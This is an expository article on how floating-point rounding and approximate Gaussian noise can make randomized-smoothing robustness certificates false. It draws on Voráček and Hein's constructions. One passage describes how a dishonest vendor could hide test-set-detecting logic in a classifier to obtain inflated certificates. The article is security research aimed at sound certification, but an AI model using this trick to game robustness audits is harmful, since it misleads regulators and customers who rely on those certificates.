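# Numerical errors in randomized smoothing certificates, and sound ways to compute them

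## What a randomized smoothing certificate claims and how it is computed

Randomized smoothing is a way to certify that a classifier's answer on a given input stays the same when someone alters that input slightly. A program classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a clear majority, a theorem gives a distance, based on the size of the majority, such that no alteration shorter than that distance can change the answer. The certificate consists of the answer and the distance.

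The theorem assumes real numbers, exact Gaussian noise and exact probabilities. A program uses rounded numbers, approximately Gaussian noise and library routines with small errors, so it can output a false certificate even though the theorem is true. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs classifiers for which this happens and proposes a procedure that prevents it.

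Randomized smoothing exists because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough that a neural network classifies them differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say these are simple to construct with much the same gradient-descent methods that train the networks, and describe a cycle in which each new defence is defeated by a new attack. A certificate is meant to end that cycle because it covers every change within the certified distance, whatever attack produced it.

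Distance means Euclidean distance, where each pixel value of an image is a coordinate, usually scaled from 0 to 1. An alteration of length 1 could change one pixel value from 0 to 1, shift 100 values by about 25 of the 255 intensity steps each, or shift 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

### The theorem and why it holds

The base classifier, F, is the ordinary classifier that the program runs on the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier takes an input x and returns the class that F gives most often when every coordinate of x receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Lecuyer and colleagues used tools from differential privacy to prove the first robustness guarantee for smoothed classifiers, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one, but both understated the radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the exact radius in *Certified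 Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Suppose F returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p exceeds 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier returns A at x + δ for every shift δ shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. For example, it turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 1.28, and 0.999 into about 3.09. The certified radius R is 0.64 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

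(With more than two classes there is a sharper formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Setting q = 1 − p gives back the simple one. Cohen and colleagues settle for that because, in their experience, the votes that A loses mostly go to a single runner-up anyway.)

The proof relies on the overlap between the distribution of noisy copies of x and that of noisy copies of x + δ. Both are Gaussian with the same shape but different centres, and they largely overlap when δ is short compared with σ. When δ has length σ, they share about 62% of their probability mass, however many pixels the image has. F assigns a given noisy image the same class whichever distribution it came from, so the votes around x carry information about the votes around x + δ.

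How much information? That depends on where F returns A, and the proof takes the worst arrangement. Among all base classifiers that return A with probability p around x, which one returns A least often around x + δ? The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests, settles it. *Hierarchical Randomized Smothing* (2023) gives the intuition: the least robust classifier assigns A to points that are likely around x and unlikely around x + δ. An adversary who designs F has to spend probability p on class A, as measured around x, and wants to buy as little probability as possible around x + δ. So the adversary starts with the points where the ratio of the second density to the first is lowest. At a point z this ratio equals

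exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The only thing about z that enters is its position along the direction of δ. The cheapest points therefore fill a half-space, everything up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and for the total around x to come to p that boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. Measured from x + δ it lies ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer. The worst possible F thus returns A around x + δ with probability

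Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a shift of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the votes, and a shift of 0.64 may bring it down to 50%.

This argument places no restrictions on F. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, and it is why the method applies to networks far too large to analyse. It also means that F's output may depend on the last binary digit of one pixel, so a rounding error cannot be ignored just because it is small.

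The formula is also tight, meaning that for any shift longer than R, some base classifier consistent with p has a smoothed answer that changes. The half-space classifier in the proof is one example. R therefore has no margin to absorb an overestimate of p. Particular classifiers may well be more robust than their certificates. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose smoothed answer never changes, even though the radius the theorem certifies can be made arbitrarily close to zero. But someone who knows only p cannot tell whether a classifier has this extra robustness.

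A certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a useless classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 on every input and so has a certificate everywhere. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, which bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, possibly the correct one.

### The standard procedure

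For a neural network, nobody can compute the exact probability that F returns A, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is the standard procedure.

1. The program adds a small number of independent noise vectors to x, by default 100, and runs F on the results. The most frequent class becomes the candidate, A.
2. It draws a fresh sample of n noise vectors, by default 100,000, runs F again, and counts the k copies that F assigns to A.
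3. From k and n it computes the Clopper–Pearson lower bound p, a lower confidence bound on the true probability of A. This is the value of p at which k or more successes in n independent trials would have probability exactly α.
4. If p exceeds 1/2, the program returns the class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

The second sample has to be fresh because A was picked for having the most votes in the first, and reusing those votes would bias the estimate of its probability upwards. Picking the wrong class in the first step does little harm. If A is not the class that F favours, its true probability is at most 1/2, so the lower bound can exceed 1/2 only if it is above the true probability.

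That happens with probability at most α, the failure probability, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. A certificate is false if the smoothed classifier's answer changes within the certified radius. The bound applies to each input separately, so certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, can produce up to ten false certificates on average through unlucky sampling. The derivation of the bound makes no allowance for rounding errors. A procedure is sound if each certificate it computes on a real machine is false with probability at most α.

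The most favourable case shows how the numbers behave. Let all 100,000 copies in the second sample go to A. If the true probability of A were p, a unanimous vote would have probability pⁿ, so the lower bound solves pⁿ = α:

p = α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹ of this value is about 3.81, so the certified radius is about 3.81σ. No base classifier can get a larger radius from this sample size, even one that returns A on every input. If the classifier had returned a different class for 1,000 of the copies, p would be about 0.989 and the radius about 2.29σ.

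The maximum certifiable radius grows slowly with the number of samples. A million unanimous votes certify a radius of about 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ needs about 10⁵ samples, which is the right order of magnitude; solving the equation gives roughly 218,000. At σ = 0.25 their maximum is 0.95, and the limit shows in their CIFAR-10 results, where they certify a correct answer for 25% of the images at radius 0.75 and for none at radius 1.

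The sampling is slow. On a single graphics processor, one certificate took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 processor-hours at that rate. Its method replaces the sampling at deployment with a trained predictor, but it still calibrates that predictor against Clopper–Pearson bounds and converts the predictor's output to a radius with σΦ⁻¹.

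### Floating-point numbers

Neural networks commonly run in single precision, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent e, and 23 bits hold the mantissa m, the digits after the binary point. Apart from a few special patterns for zero, infinity and the like, the bits stand for

±(1 + m) × 2^(e − 127),

with m a fraction from 0 up to just below 1.

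Since the mantissa has 23 bits at every magnitude, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their magnitude. Between 1/2 and 1 the gap is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Between 1 and 2 it is twice as large, and between 2 and 4 it doubles again. Around 0.001 it is 2⁻³³, about 10⁻¹⁰.

In floating-point addition, written ⊕, the processor rewrites the number with the smaller exponent to match the larger exponent, adds the two numbers, and rounds the sum to the nearest number that the format can represent. (In a tie, the usual rule picks the neighbour whose last bit is zero.) For example, a pixel value might be 210/255, about 0.82, and a noise value might be near 0.001. The noise value is a multiple of 2⁻³³, but the sum has to be a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, so rounding discards the last nine bits of the noise.

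Voráček and Hein illustrate the consequences with a toy eight-bit format, where the gaps between numbers are wide enough to see. Two different noise values can give the same result in this format. For example, 6.5 ⊕ 4.5 = 11, and 6.5 ⊕ 4.75 = 11 too, because the exact sum 11.25 lies halfway between the representable numbers 11 and 11.5 and is rounded to 11. There are also results that no noise value can produce. Adding the neighbouring numbers −4.5 and −4.25 to 6.5 gives 2 and 2.25. The format can represent 2.125, but no addend turns 6.5 into it, so a noisy pixel with the value 2.125 cannot have started out as 6.5.

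### Three meanings of "the smoothed classifier"

Rounding splits the smoothed classifier into an ideal one and one that the machine implements, and a user sees neither of them directly.

The ideal smoothed classifier is the one in the theorem, with real arithmetic and exact Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) points out that it is deterministic, despite the word "randomized", because its output depends on exact probabilities, which the paper supposes are known.

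The machine's smoothed classifier returns the class that F gives most often to x ⊕ ε, where ε is the noise produced by the program's generator. This is also a definite function of x, but it may differ from the ideal smoothed classifier. The standard procedure counts votes by sampling the machine's classifier, then converts the count into a radius using a theorem about the ideal one. A sound procedure has to make it valid to apply the theorem to those votes.

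The user of a deployed system sees a finite majority vote. Cohen and colleagues provide a routine for this that takes less computation than certification. It classifies perhaps 100 noisy copies, tests whether the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain, and abstains if it is not. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

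A plain majority vote without such a test is unreliable near a tie. If F returns A with probability 0.51 and otherwise one other class, A loses a vote of 100 outright about 38% of the time, although the smoothed classifier's answer is A. A changed vote inside the certified radius is therefore weak evidence that the certificate is false. Voráček and Hein insist that a claimed counterexample needs a confidence bound at the shifted input, just as the certificate needed one at x. An abstention is not a counterexample either. Near the edge of the radius, an adversary may be able to lower the probability of A to just above 1/2. The tested vote mostly abstains there, but the certificate is still true.

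### The premises of the proof

A certificate from the standard procedure inherits the guarantee of the theorem only if four premises hold on the machine that computed it.

(1) The noisy inputs have the distribution the theorem assumes, both around x and around every shifted input within the radius. The proof needs this because it compares two Gaussians that differ only in their centres. The procedure samples only around x and assumes that the distribution around each shifted input is the same apart from its centre. Since ⊕ rounds differently for different starting values, the distributions on the machine can overlap much less than the Gaussians do, which can produce false certificates.

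(2) The noise samples are independent and Gaussian. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires independence, and the formula for R requires the Gaussian distribution. In practice, software generates a pseudo-random sequence that is fully determined by its seed, then converts it into approximately normal numbers using floating-point operations. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers an attacker who tampers with the generator.

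(3) F is one fixed function, or a random one whose output does not depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein give a counterexample that shows why the theorem needs this condition. Suppose F returns class 0 on its first million calls and class 1 on every later call. Each certificate uses 100,100 calls at the default settings, so the first nine inputs receive class 0 with the maximum radius of 3.81σ, and every input from the eleventh onwards receives class 1 with the same radius. If the first and eleventh inputs are the same image, the program has certified two contradictory answers for it.

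(4) The program does not compute the confidence bound or the radius too high. A value of p that is too low reduces the radius but leaves the certificate true, while one that is too high may certify shifts that change the answer. Numerical library routines only approximate p and Φ⁻¹(p), and few papers mention this. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) is an exception. It says that its confidence statements hold in real arithmetic and does not claim floating-point soundness. It also keeps every vote count on file, so that a validated routine can later replace the ordinary one without rerunning the network.

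## How adding noise in floating point produces false certificates

A base classifier receives x ⊕ ε, whose last few binary digits can reveal which x it came from. Voráček and Hein (ICLR 2023) use those digits to violate premise (1). They build classifiers that give one answer on nearly every noisy copy of a chosen image and another on most noisy copies of a close neighbour, although the ideal Gaussians around the two images overlap almost completely.

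### Numbers that floating-point addition cannot reach

In the toy eight-bit format, no number can be added to 6.5 to give 2.125. That would take −4.375, which the format cannot represent because, with four mantissa bits, its numbers are 1/4 apart between 4 and 8. Between 2 and 4 they are 1/8 apart, so the format can represent 2.125 itself. Adding noise to 6.5 cannot give 2.375 either, for the same reason. Adding −0.875 to 3 does give 2.125, and the format can represent −0.875 exactly. A noisy pixel with the value 2.125 could therefore have started at 3 but not at 6.5.

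Voráček and Hein turn this into a base classifier that takes a single number. For a fixed a, let

F_a(x) = 1 if (x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x, and 0 otherwise,

where ⊖ is floating-point subtraction. In real arithmetic, subtracting a and adding it back changes nothing, so F_a would return 1 everywhere. In the toy format with a = 6.5, the input 2.25 gives −4.25 after the subtraction and 2.25 again after the addition, so F_a returns 1. The input 2.125 gives −4.375, which rounds to −4.5, and adding 6.5 then gives 2. F_a returns 0.

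A number x is reachable from a if some representable n satisfies a ⊕ n = x, and F_a is very nearly a test for this. If F_a returns 1, then x is certainly reachable, since x ⊖ a is itself an addend that leads to it. Conversely, suppose x = a ⊕ n for some n. Reiser and Knuth showed in 1975 that

((n ⊕ a) ⊖ a) ⊕ a = n ⊕ a

holds with rare exceptions, and this is exactly the condition for F_a to return 1. In an earlier workshop version, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022), the exceptions turn up about once in 10⁸ random trials. A program could test reachability exactly, but the authors prefer F_a because it is so short. They take its simplicity as a hint that standard networks might compute something like it.

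### A false certificate for one pixel

Their first example fits in nine lines of Python. It sets a = 210/255, a fairly bright pixel value, with σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 100,000 noise samples. The input has one coordinate, so distance is the difference between two pixel values.

Around a, F_a returns 1 on every noisy copy, as it should, since every copy came from adding something to a. To keep the code short, Voráček and Hein replace the Clopper–Pearson bound with Hoeffding's bound, which subtracts a fixed margin from the observed share of votes:

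√(ln(1/α) / 2n) = √(6.91 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0059.

That leaves p ≈ 0.994 and a certified radius of 1.26. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives 1.9.

The value 0 is 0.82 away from a, well inside both radii. But F_a returns 1 on only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore returns 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0, so the certificate is false.

Sampling error cannot explain the 46% vote share. With 100,000 samples, the standard error of a vote share near one half is about 0.16 percentage points, so 46% is about 25 standard errors below a tie. The shift of 0.82 is also well inside the certified radius. If the Clopper–Pearson bound at point a were a valid input to the theorem, this shift could lower the vote for class 1 only to about 98%.

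With the same F_a, the standard procedure also certifies class 1 for the pixel value 200/255, with a radius large enough to cover every pixel value from 0 to 1. That certificate is also false at 0, so the example does not depend on certifying the special value a itself.

### Why the theorem does not apply

False certificates arise because the noise values are already floating-point numbers before the program adds them. Rounding the sum discards digits but does no harm by itself. The derivation below uses the theorem and the spacing of floating-point numbers.

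Suppose first that a machine could draw an exact real-valued Gaussian ε, compute x + ε exactly, and round only the result. The base classifier F would then return F(rd(x + ε)), where rd denotes rounding. We can treat the rounding as part of the base classifier by defining G(z) = F(rd(z)) for every real number z. The theorem requires only that the base classifier be a fixed function and that its input be x plus exact Gaussian noise. G meets both conditions, so the certificate is true however coarse the rounding is.

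On such a machine, the rounded sum rd(a + ε) could be any representable number, including those that a ⊕ n skips, so F_a would sometimes return 0 on noisy copies of a as well. Counting the skipped numbers, by the method described below, gives a vote of about 88% for class 1 and a radius of about 0.59. The certified region around a then does not reach 0, as is required for the certificate to be true.

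A real program draws a noise value n from the floating-point numbers and computes rd(x + n). The final rounding is the same as before and can again become part of the base classifier. But the noise is now discrete, so the possible sums before rounding are the floating-point grid shifted by x. This grid is uneven. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) counts about 2¹⁷ double-precision numbers between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³², but only about 2¹⁴ between 100 and 100 + 2⁻³². Because of this unevenness, shifting the grid by two different inputs gives two different sets of points.

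Floating-point noise undermines the proof at the Neyman–Pearson step, where the adversary looks for points that are likely around x and unlikely around x + δ. With Gaussian noise, every point has positive density around both inputs, so any set of points that has positive probability around x also has positive probability around x + δ. With floating-point noise, some points have positive probability around x and zero probability around x + δ. The adversary can assign A to those points, which raises the probability of A around x without raising it around x + δ.

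The final rounding hides the difference between the two grids in most places. Where the sum is near 210/255, the noise values are small and more finely spaced than the sums, so rounding fills every gap. Gaps remain where the noise cancels most of x, leaving a sum smaller in magnitude than the noise. For example, a sum near 0.01 requires noise near −0.81, where double-precision numbers are 2⁻⁵³ apart. Double-precision numbers near 0.01 are 2⁻⁵⁹ apart, so only one in 64 of them is reachable from 210/255. Noisy copies of 0 have no gaps, because 0 ⊕ n is n.

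Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*. Let u be the gap between x and the next double-precision number. Then x ⊕ n is a multiple of u/2 for every n. Their proof, given here for positive x between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹, has two cases.

- If n is below −2ᵏ⁻¹, its magnitude is large enough that n is itself a multiple of u/2. So is x, and therefore so is the sum.
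- Otherwise the sum is at least 2ᵏ⁻¹, and every representable number of that size is a multiple of u/2.

For x = 210/255 in double precision, u/2 is 2⁻⁵⁴. Floating-point numbers of magnitude below 1/4 can fall between multiples of 2⁻⁵⁴, and the ones that do are never noisy copies of 210/255.

The 46% figure comes from calculating the exact share of reachable numbers in each region, one range of n at a time. When x = 0, the noisy copy equals the noise value, so the probabilities below are those of a Gaussian with σ = 0.5, assuming the last digits of the noise value are effectively random.

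| Noisy copy of 0 | Probability | Share reachable from 210/255 | Contribution to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.324 | 0.259 | all | 0.259 |
| 0.25 to 0.324 | 0.050 | 1/2 | 0.025 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.093 | 1/4 | 0.023 |
| −0.125 to 0.125 | 0.197 | 1/8 or less | 0.016 |
| −0.176 to −0.125 | 0.039 | 1/4 | 0.010 |
| −0.25 to −0.176 | 0.054 | 1/8 | 0.007 |
| −0.5 to −0.25 | 0.150 | 1/4 | 0.037 |
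| −1 to −0.5 | 0.136 | 1/2 | 0.068 |
| below −1 | 0.023 | 1/2 or all | 0.018 |

The contributions add up to 0.463, which matches the 0.46 that Voráček and Hein measured. The count also explains the false certificate at 200/255. Like 210/255, that value lies between 1/2 and 1, so its noisy copies fall on nearly the same grid, and roughly 96% of them pass the test.

Higher precision does not help. Going from single to double precision shrinks every gap in the grid by the same factor, and the shares in the table depend only on the ratios between gaps, so they barely change. Voráček and Hein ran their examples in both single and double precision and expect half precision to behave the same way. The theorem depends on how much probability two distributions share, and that can fall a long way however small the perturbation of each pixel is, so it can mislead to think of the problem as an error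 of size 10⁻⁸.

### The same leak in differential privacy

The weakness was already known in differential privacy, where a program adds noise to a statistic to prevent anyone from inferring one person's data from the published result. An attacker there tries to work out the true value from the noisy output. In randomized smoothing, the base classifier is in the attacker's position because it receives the noisy image and its designer wants it to behave differently depending on the original image.

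Mironov showed in 2012 that the usual way of generating Laplace noise, which is more sharply peaked than Gaussian noise, makes some double-precision outputs impossible for a given true value. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) reports that later work extended this attack to Gaussian noise. Mironov's attack relied partly on defects in the noise generator, whereas F_a uses only the addition of noise.

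Haney and colleagues show that carefully generated noise can still leak the true value if it is added in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The developers of two privacy libraries, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, had responded to Mironov's attack by generating noise with an arbitrary-precision package, so that every floating-point value could occur as noise. They then added the noise to the true value in the ordinary way. If the true value is 1, every output is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but if it is 0, the output is the noise itself, which is often not such a multiple. With Laplace noise of scale 1, about a quarter of the outputs for a true value of 0 revealed that the true value was not 1. IBM's library diffprivlib, which had tried a different remedy, had the same problem.

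So a better generator of floating-point noise cannot make the standard procedure sound. Haney and colleagues recommend centring the sampler on the true value and rounding once, which is the harmless case in the derivation above. Voráček and Hein's repair for images uses the same idea, and it certifies a radius of only 0.6 on the one-pixel example.

### From one pixel to whole images

An image classifier could apply F_a to one pixel and ignore the others. Every image with the value 210/255 at that pixel would get class 1 with radius 1.26, and every image with the value 0 there would get class 0. Two such images that are otherwise identical are only 0.82 apart, which is within the certified radius, so their different classes contradict the certificate.

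Using all the pixels makes it much worse. For an image a with pixel values a₁, …, a_d, Voráček and Hein define

G_a(x) = 1 if (xᵢ ⊖ aᵢ) ⊕ aᵢ = xᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise.

G_a returns 1 only if every pixel of the noisy image is reachable from the corresponding pixel of a. Noisy copies of a pass this test almost without exception, and with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples the standard procedure certifies the maximum radius of 3.81. (If the rare exceptions to the Reiser–Knuth identity do occur once in 10⁸ trials, about one noisy CIFAR-10 image in 30,000 fails by accident, which costs very little radius.)

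G_a returns 1 on a noisy copy of a different image only if the copy passes all d tests. Voráček and Hein brightened every image in the CIFAR-10 test set by one intensity step, 1/255, at 512 random positions out of 3,072. Each altered image is less than 0.09 from the original, a difference no person would see. G_a returned 1 on at most 20% of each altered image's noisy copies, although by the theorem a shift that short should have left the vote above 99.9%.

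Each altered pixel contributes very little to that collapse. If 512 independent tests together let 20% of copies through, each one lets through 99.7% on average. Changing the outcome for about three noisy values in a thousand at each altered pixel is therefore enough to invalidate a certificate whose radius is more than forty times the size of the alteration.

The authors also estimate how little two noisy distributions can overlap. They take a pixel value a of at least 5/255, with σ = 1, and search the pixel values within 2/255 of it for the b from which noisy copies of a are least often reachable. For the best b, the chance that a noisy copy of a is also reachable from b is below 0.99, and for most values of a it is lower still. Now take a CIFAR-10 image in which at least half of the 3,072 values are that bright, and move each of those to its best b. The noise is independent from pixel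 to pixel, so the chance that a noisy copy of the first image could also be a noisy copy of the second is at most

0.99¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The ideal Gaussians around these two images would share more than 80% of their probability. In floating point, however, there is only about a 2% chance that 100,000 noisy copies of the first image include even one that the second image could have produced. The standard procedure would therefore infer the votes around the second image from a sample that, without some assumption about F, contains no information about them.

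This result applies to a neighbour chosen to make the overlap small. In one dimension the overlap can be substantial, and 46% of the noisy copies of 0 could have come from 210/255. Dark pixels also leak less information, and the bound of 0.99 does not cover values below 5/255. The signal from each pixel is weak, but combining a large number of pixels gives near-certainty.

### A false certificate on every test image

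G_a gives a large radius to one image. To cover a set A of images, let H_A(x) = 1 if G_a(x) = 1 for at least one image a in A, and 0 otherwise. H_A recognizes noisy copies of the images in A. If A is the CIFAR-10 test set, the smoothed version of H_A has a large certified radius at every test image, but small random alterations to a test image still change its answer.

H_A gives the same class to every image on its list, so it would be useless for classifying photographs. Voráček and Hein fix this by using two lists. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, called class 0 and class 1, and take 500 test images from each to form the lists X₀ and X₁. Their classifier M handles a noisy image as follows.

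1. If H returns 1 for the list X₁, M returns class 1.
2. If H returns 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₀, M returns class 0.
3. If the noisy image matches neither list, M looks at the first pixel and returns class 1 if its value exceeds 127/255, and class 0 otherwise.

With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the standard procedure certifies the correct class at all 1,000 images with a radius of 3. Yet each of these images has an adversarial example within distance 1. (The workshop version stated the result for the whole test set. The conference version limits it to 1,000 images, because of the computing time.)

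The adversarial examples all come from one recipe. Darken every pixel except the first by 1/255, which makes the noisy copies fail both lists. Then move the first pixel by 240/255, upwards for an image of class 0 and downwards for one of class 1, so that the rule in step 3 gives the wrong answer. The length of this alteration is

√((240/255)² + 3071 × (1/255)²) ≈ 0.97.

For copies that match neither list, the first pixel gives the wrong class at least 67% of the time. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, 99,900 votes are enough to certify a radius of 3, and 50,500 are enough to show that the answer has changed. The full check takes about a day on a 64-core machine, though Voráček and Hein consider 100 noisy copies per image enough to demonstrate the effect.

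The recipe can push pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. For example, a first pixel of 0.8 would become 1.74. The certificate covers such points because the theorem holds for any real-valued input. An adversary who clipped the values to the valid range would still get the wrong answer on about 69% of the copies that match neither list.

### How a vendor could use it

M alone would not fool people for long, because it classifies any image outside its lists by a single pixel. Voráček and Hein describe how a dishonest company could hide it inside a working product. Let m(x) be the share of noisy copies of x on which M returns class 1. For a listed image, m(x) is close to 0 or 1. For any other image it is close to one half, because only the first pixel matters and the noise is large. The company's product computes m(x), uses M's answer if m(x) is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and otherwise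 uses an ordinary neural network. The product therefore gets M's impressive certificates on the listed images and behaves like the network on all others.

A simpler variant fits the standard procedure without any estimate of m. The vendor changes step 3 of M so that a noisy image matching neither list goes to the network instead of the first-pixel rule. The result is an ordinary base classifier that handles one noisy image at a time. If the smoothed network would misclassify a listed image, the certificate for that image can be false at very short distances, because after a faint alteration the noisy copies no longer match the list and the smoothed classifier returns the network's wrong answer.

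The vendor can benefit from this only if it knows the test images in advance, either because the set is public or because someone leaked it. The authors compare it with the diesel scandal, in which car makers had their engines detect laboratory tests and cut emissions only during those tests. The authors expect certification agencies to evaluate robustness certificates under rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires a level of adversarial robustness in safety-critical uses.

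An auditor who suspects this trick could bypass the lists by certifying unpublished images, or by brightening a few hundred pixels of each public image by one step before certifying it. The brightening would hardly change the radius of a classifier that doesn't use the trick. But both checks address only a known trick, and the certificate was supposed to hold for any base classifier, even one from an untrusted vendor, without the auditor having to guess how it might cheat.

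### Whether the construction is too contrived to matter

Nobody would build H_A by accident, since it compares last digits and contains a copy of the test set. It is also fragile. Voráček and Hein warn that every computation has to run in the same precision. If a program converts the images to the range from 0 to 1 in single precision and then switches to double precision, the low digits are already lost and the false certificates will probably disappear. One could conclude that the examples depend on an unusual program and that neural networks are not affected.

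The architecture of a neural network gives no protection, however, because a standard network can implement H_A with only linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, as Voráček and Hein point out. For a single pixel, the first layer can compute x ⊖ a and its negative, and the ReLUs keep whichever is positive. The second layer recombines them and adds a as its bias term, which gives (x ⊖ a) ⊕ a. A third layer subtracts x, which spare units have carried forward, and a large weight magnifies any difference. In real arithmetic this part of the network outputs zero for every input, so someone analysing the weights as real numbers could delete it as dead code.

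More general results support the same conclusion. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) proves that ReLU networks running in floating point can memorise any finite set of input–output pairs. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies when a network can exactly represent every function between given sets of floating-point numbers. To do so, its first layer must distinguish any two different inputs, even if they differ only in the last digit. Practical implementations of ReLU, sigmoid, GELU and several other activation functions meet the paper's sufficient conditions, but a correctly rounded cosine does not. The implementations meet these conditions whatever order the hardware adds terms in, and even when it computes the activation functions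 slightly wrong.

F_a, G_a, H_A and M are all functions of this kind, so networks of ordinary design can compute them. This proves that such networks exist, but doesn't show whether training would produce them. For a trained network to fail in the same way, its answer on a sizeable share of noisy copies would have to depend on the last digits of the pixel values, and in different ways around neighbouring images. Training on noisy photographs does not obviously reward this dependence.

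The available evidence fits this expectation. Voráček and Hein compared certificates from the standard procedure with those from their sound one on several trained image classifiers and found no substantial differences. They report no naturally trained network whose certificate fails because noise was added in floating point, but they caution that the absence of a counterexample proves nothing. A separate claim to have attacked trained networks is disputed.

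The strength of the objection depends on who chose the base classifier. A research group that trains its own network and runs the standard procedure has good reason to think that this error did not affect its radii, though its guarantee then rests on a judgement about the network and is no longer a theorem. A regulator or customer who receives a classifier from someone else cannot make that judgement from the certificate, because the vote counts of G_a at the image a look exactly like those of a perfectly robust classifier.

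## Errors in the Gaussian noise source

A program that added noise to an image without any rounding error could still violate premise (2), because the noise itself is only approximately Gaussian. Computers generate random bits, and a library routine converts them into approximately normal values. Voráček and Hein point out that, because of this routine, fixing the rounding errors in the addition does not fully restore the guarantee.

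### From random bits to Gaussian numbers

Most routines begin with uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which they make by scaling random integers. The scaling differs between libraries. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) found that these numbers were multiples of 2⁻⁵³ in Python, 1/(2³¹ − 1) in C# and 2⁻⁹⁰ in OCaml.

The Box–Muller method turns two uniform numbers, u₁ and u₂, into two Gaussian ones:

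n₁ = √(−2 ln u₁) cos(2πu₂)

n₂ = √(−2 ln u₁) sin(2πu₂)

In the plane, u₂ determines the direction of the point (n₁, n₂) from the origin, and u₁ determines its distance. When u₁ and u₂ are real-valued uniform samples and the functions are computed exactly, n₁ and n₂ are independent and exactly Gaussian.

With 24-bit uniforms, u₁ has only 2²⁴ possible values, so every point (n₁, n₂) lies on one of about 17 million circles. The circles are closest together around radius 1 and far apart in the tail, where the three largest have radii 5.77, 5.65 and 5.57. This also makes n₁ and n₂ slightly dependent, since knowing one restricts the possible values of the other. Computing the logarithm, square root and cosine adds rounding errors, so some floating-point values occur too often and others never occur.

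The Ziggurat method mostly avoids these functions. It covers the area under the bell curve with layers of equal area, picks a layer at random, and picks a random position across it. If that position is certain to lie under the curve, the method returns it. This is by far the most common case, with probability 253/256 in University of Toronto's *ZMG*, an implementation in C. Near the edge of a layer, the method compares a second random number with the height of the curve, and it uses a separate routine for the tail. The positions within each layer still form a finite grid, and the program rounds both the layer boundaries and the height of the curve.

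### What NumPy and PyTorch do

The numerical library NumPy contains both methods. According to NumPy's *What's new or different*, the `Generator` interface, introduced in version 1.17.0, uses a 256-step Ziggurat. Voráček and Hein's one-pixel example calls `randn`, which NumPy provides only through the older `RandomState` interface. That interface still uses the Box–Muller method and by default gets its random numbers from the Mersenne Twister.

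PyTorch, the library that most smoothing code uses to run neural networks, generates Gaussian noise with the Box–Muller method. On a CPU, it fills an array with uniform numbers in the array's own precision and converts them in blocks of 16, as the source code reproduced in Supermodel's *normal_fill Class* shows. The conversion code, in Supermodel's *normal_fill_16 Class*, sets u₁ = 1 − u, where 0 ≤ u < 1, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In single precision, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so u₁ is at least 2⁻²⁴ however PyTorch generates u.

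On a GPU, PyTorch generates Gaussian noise with NVIDIA's random-number library, cuRAND. It draws random bits from cuRAND's Philox generator and, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does torch.randn generate variates?*, uses cuRAND's Box–Muller functions to turn them into Gaussian samples. The reply's author knew of no documentation for the method apart from the code. GPUs and CPUs round logarithms and cosines differently, so their results can differ slightly, and an error bound for one machine may not hold for another.

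### The missing tail

Box–Muller cannot return a value larger than its largest radius. If the smallest possible u₁ is 2⁻ᵇ, the limit is

σ√(2b ln 2).

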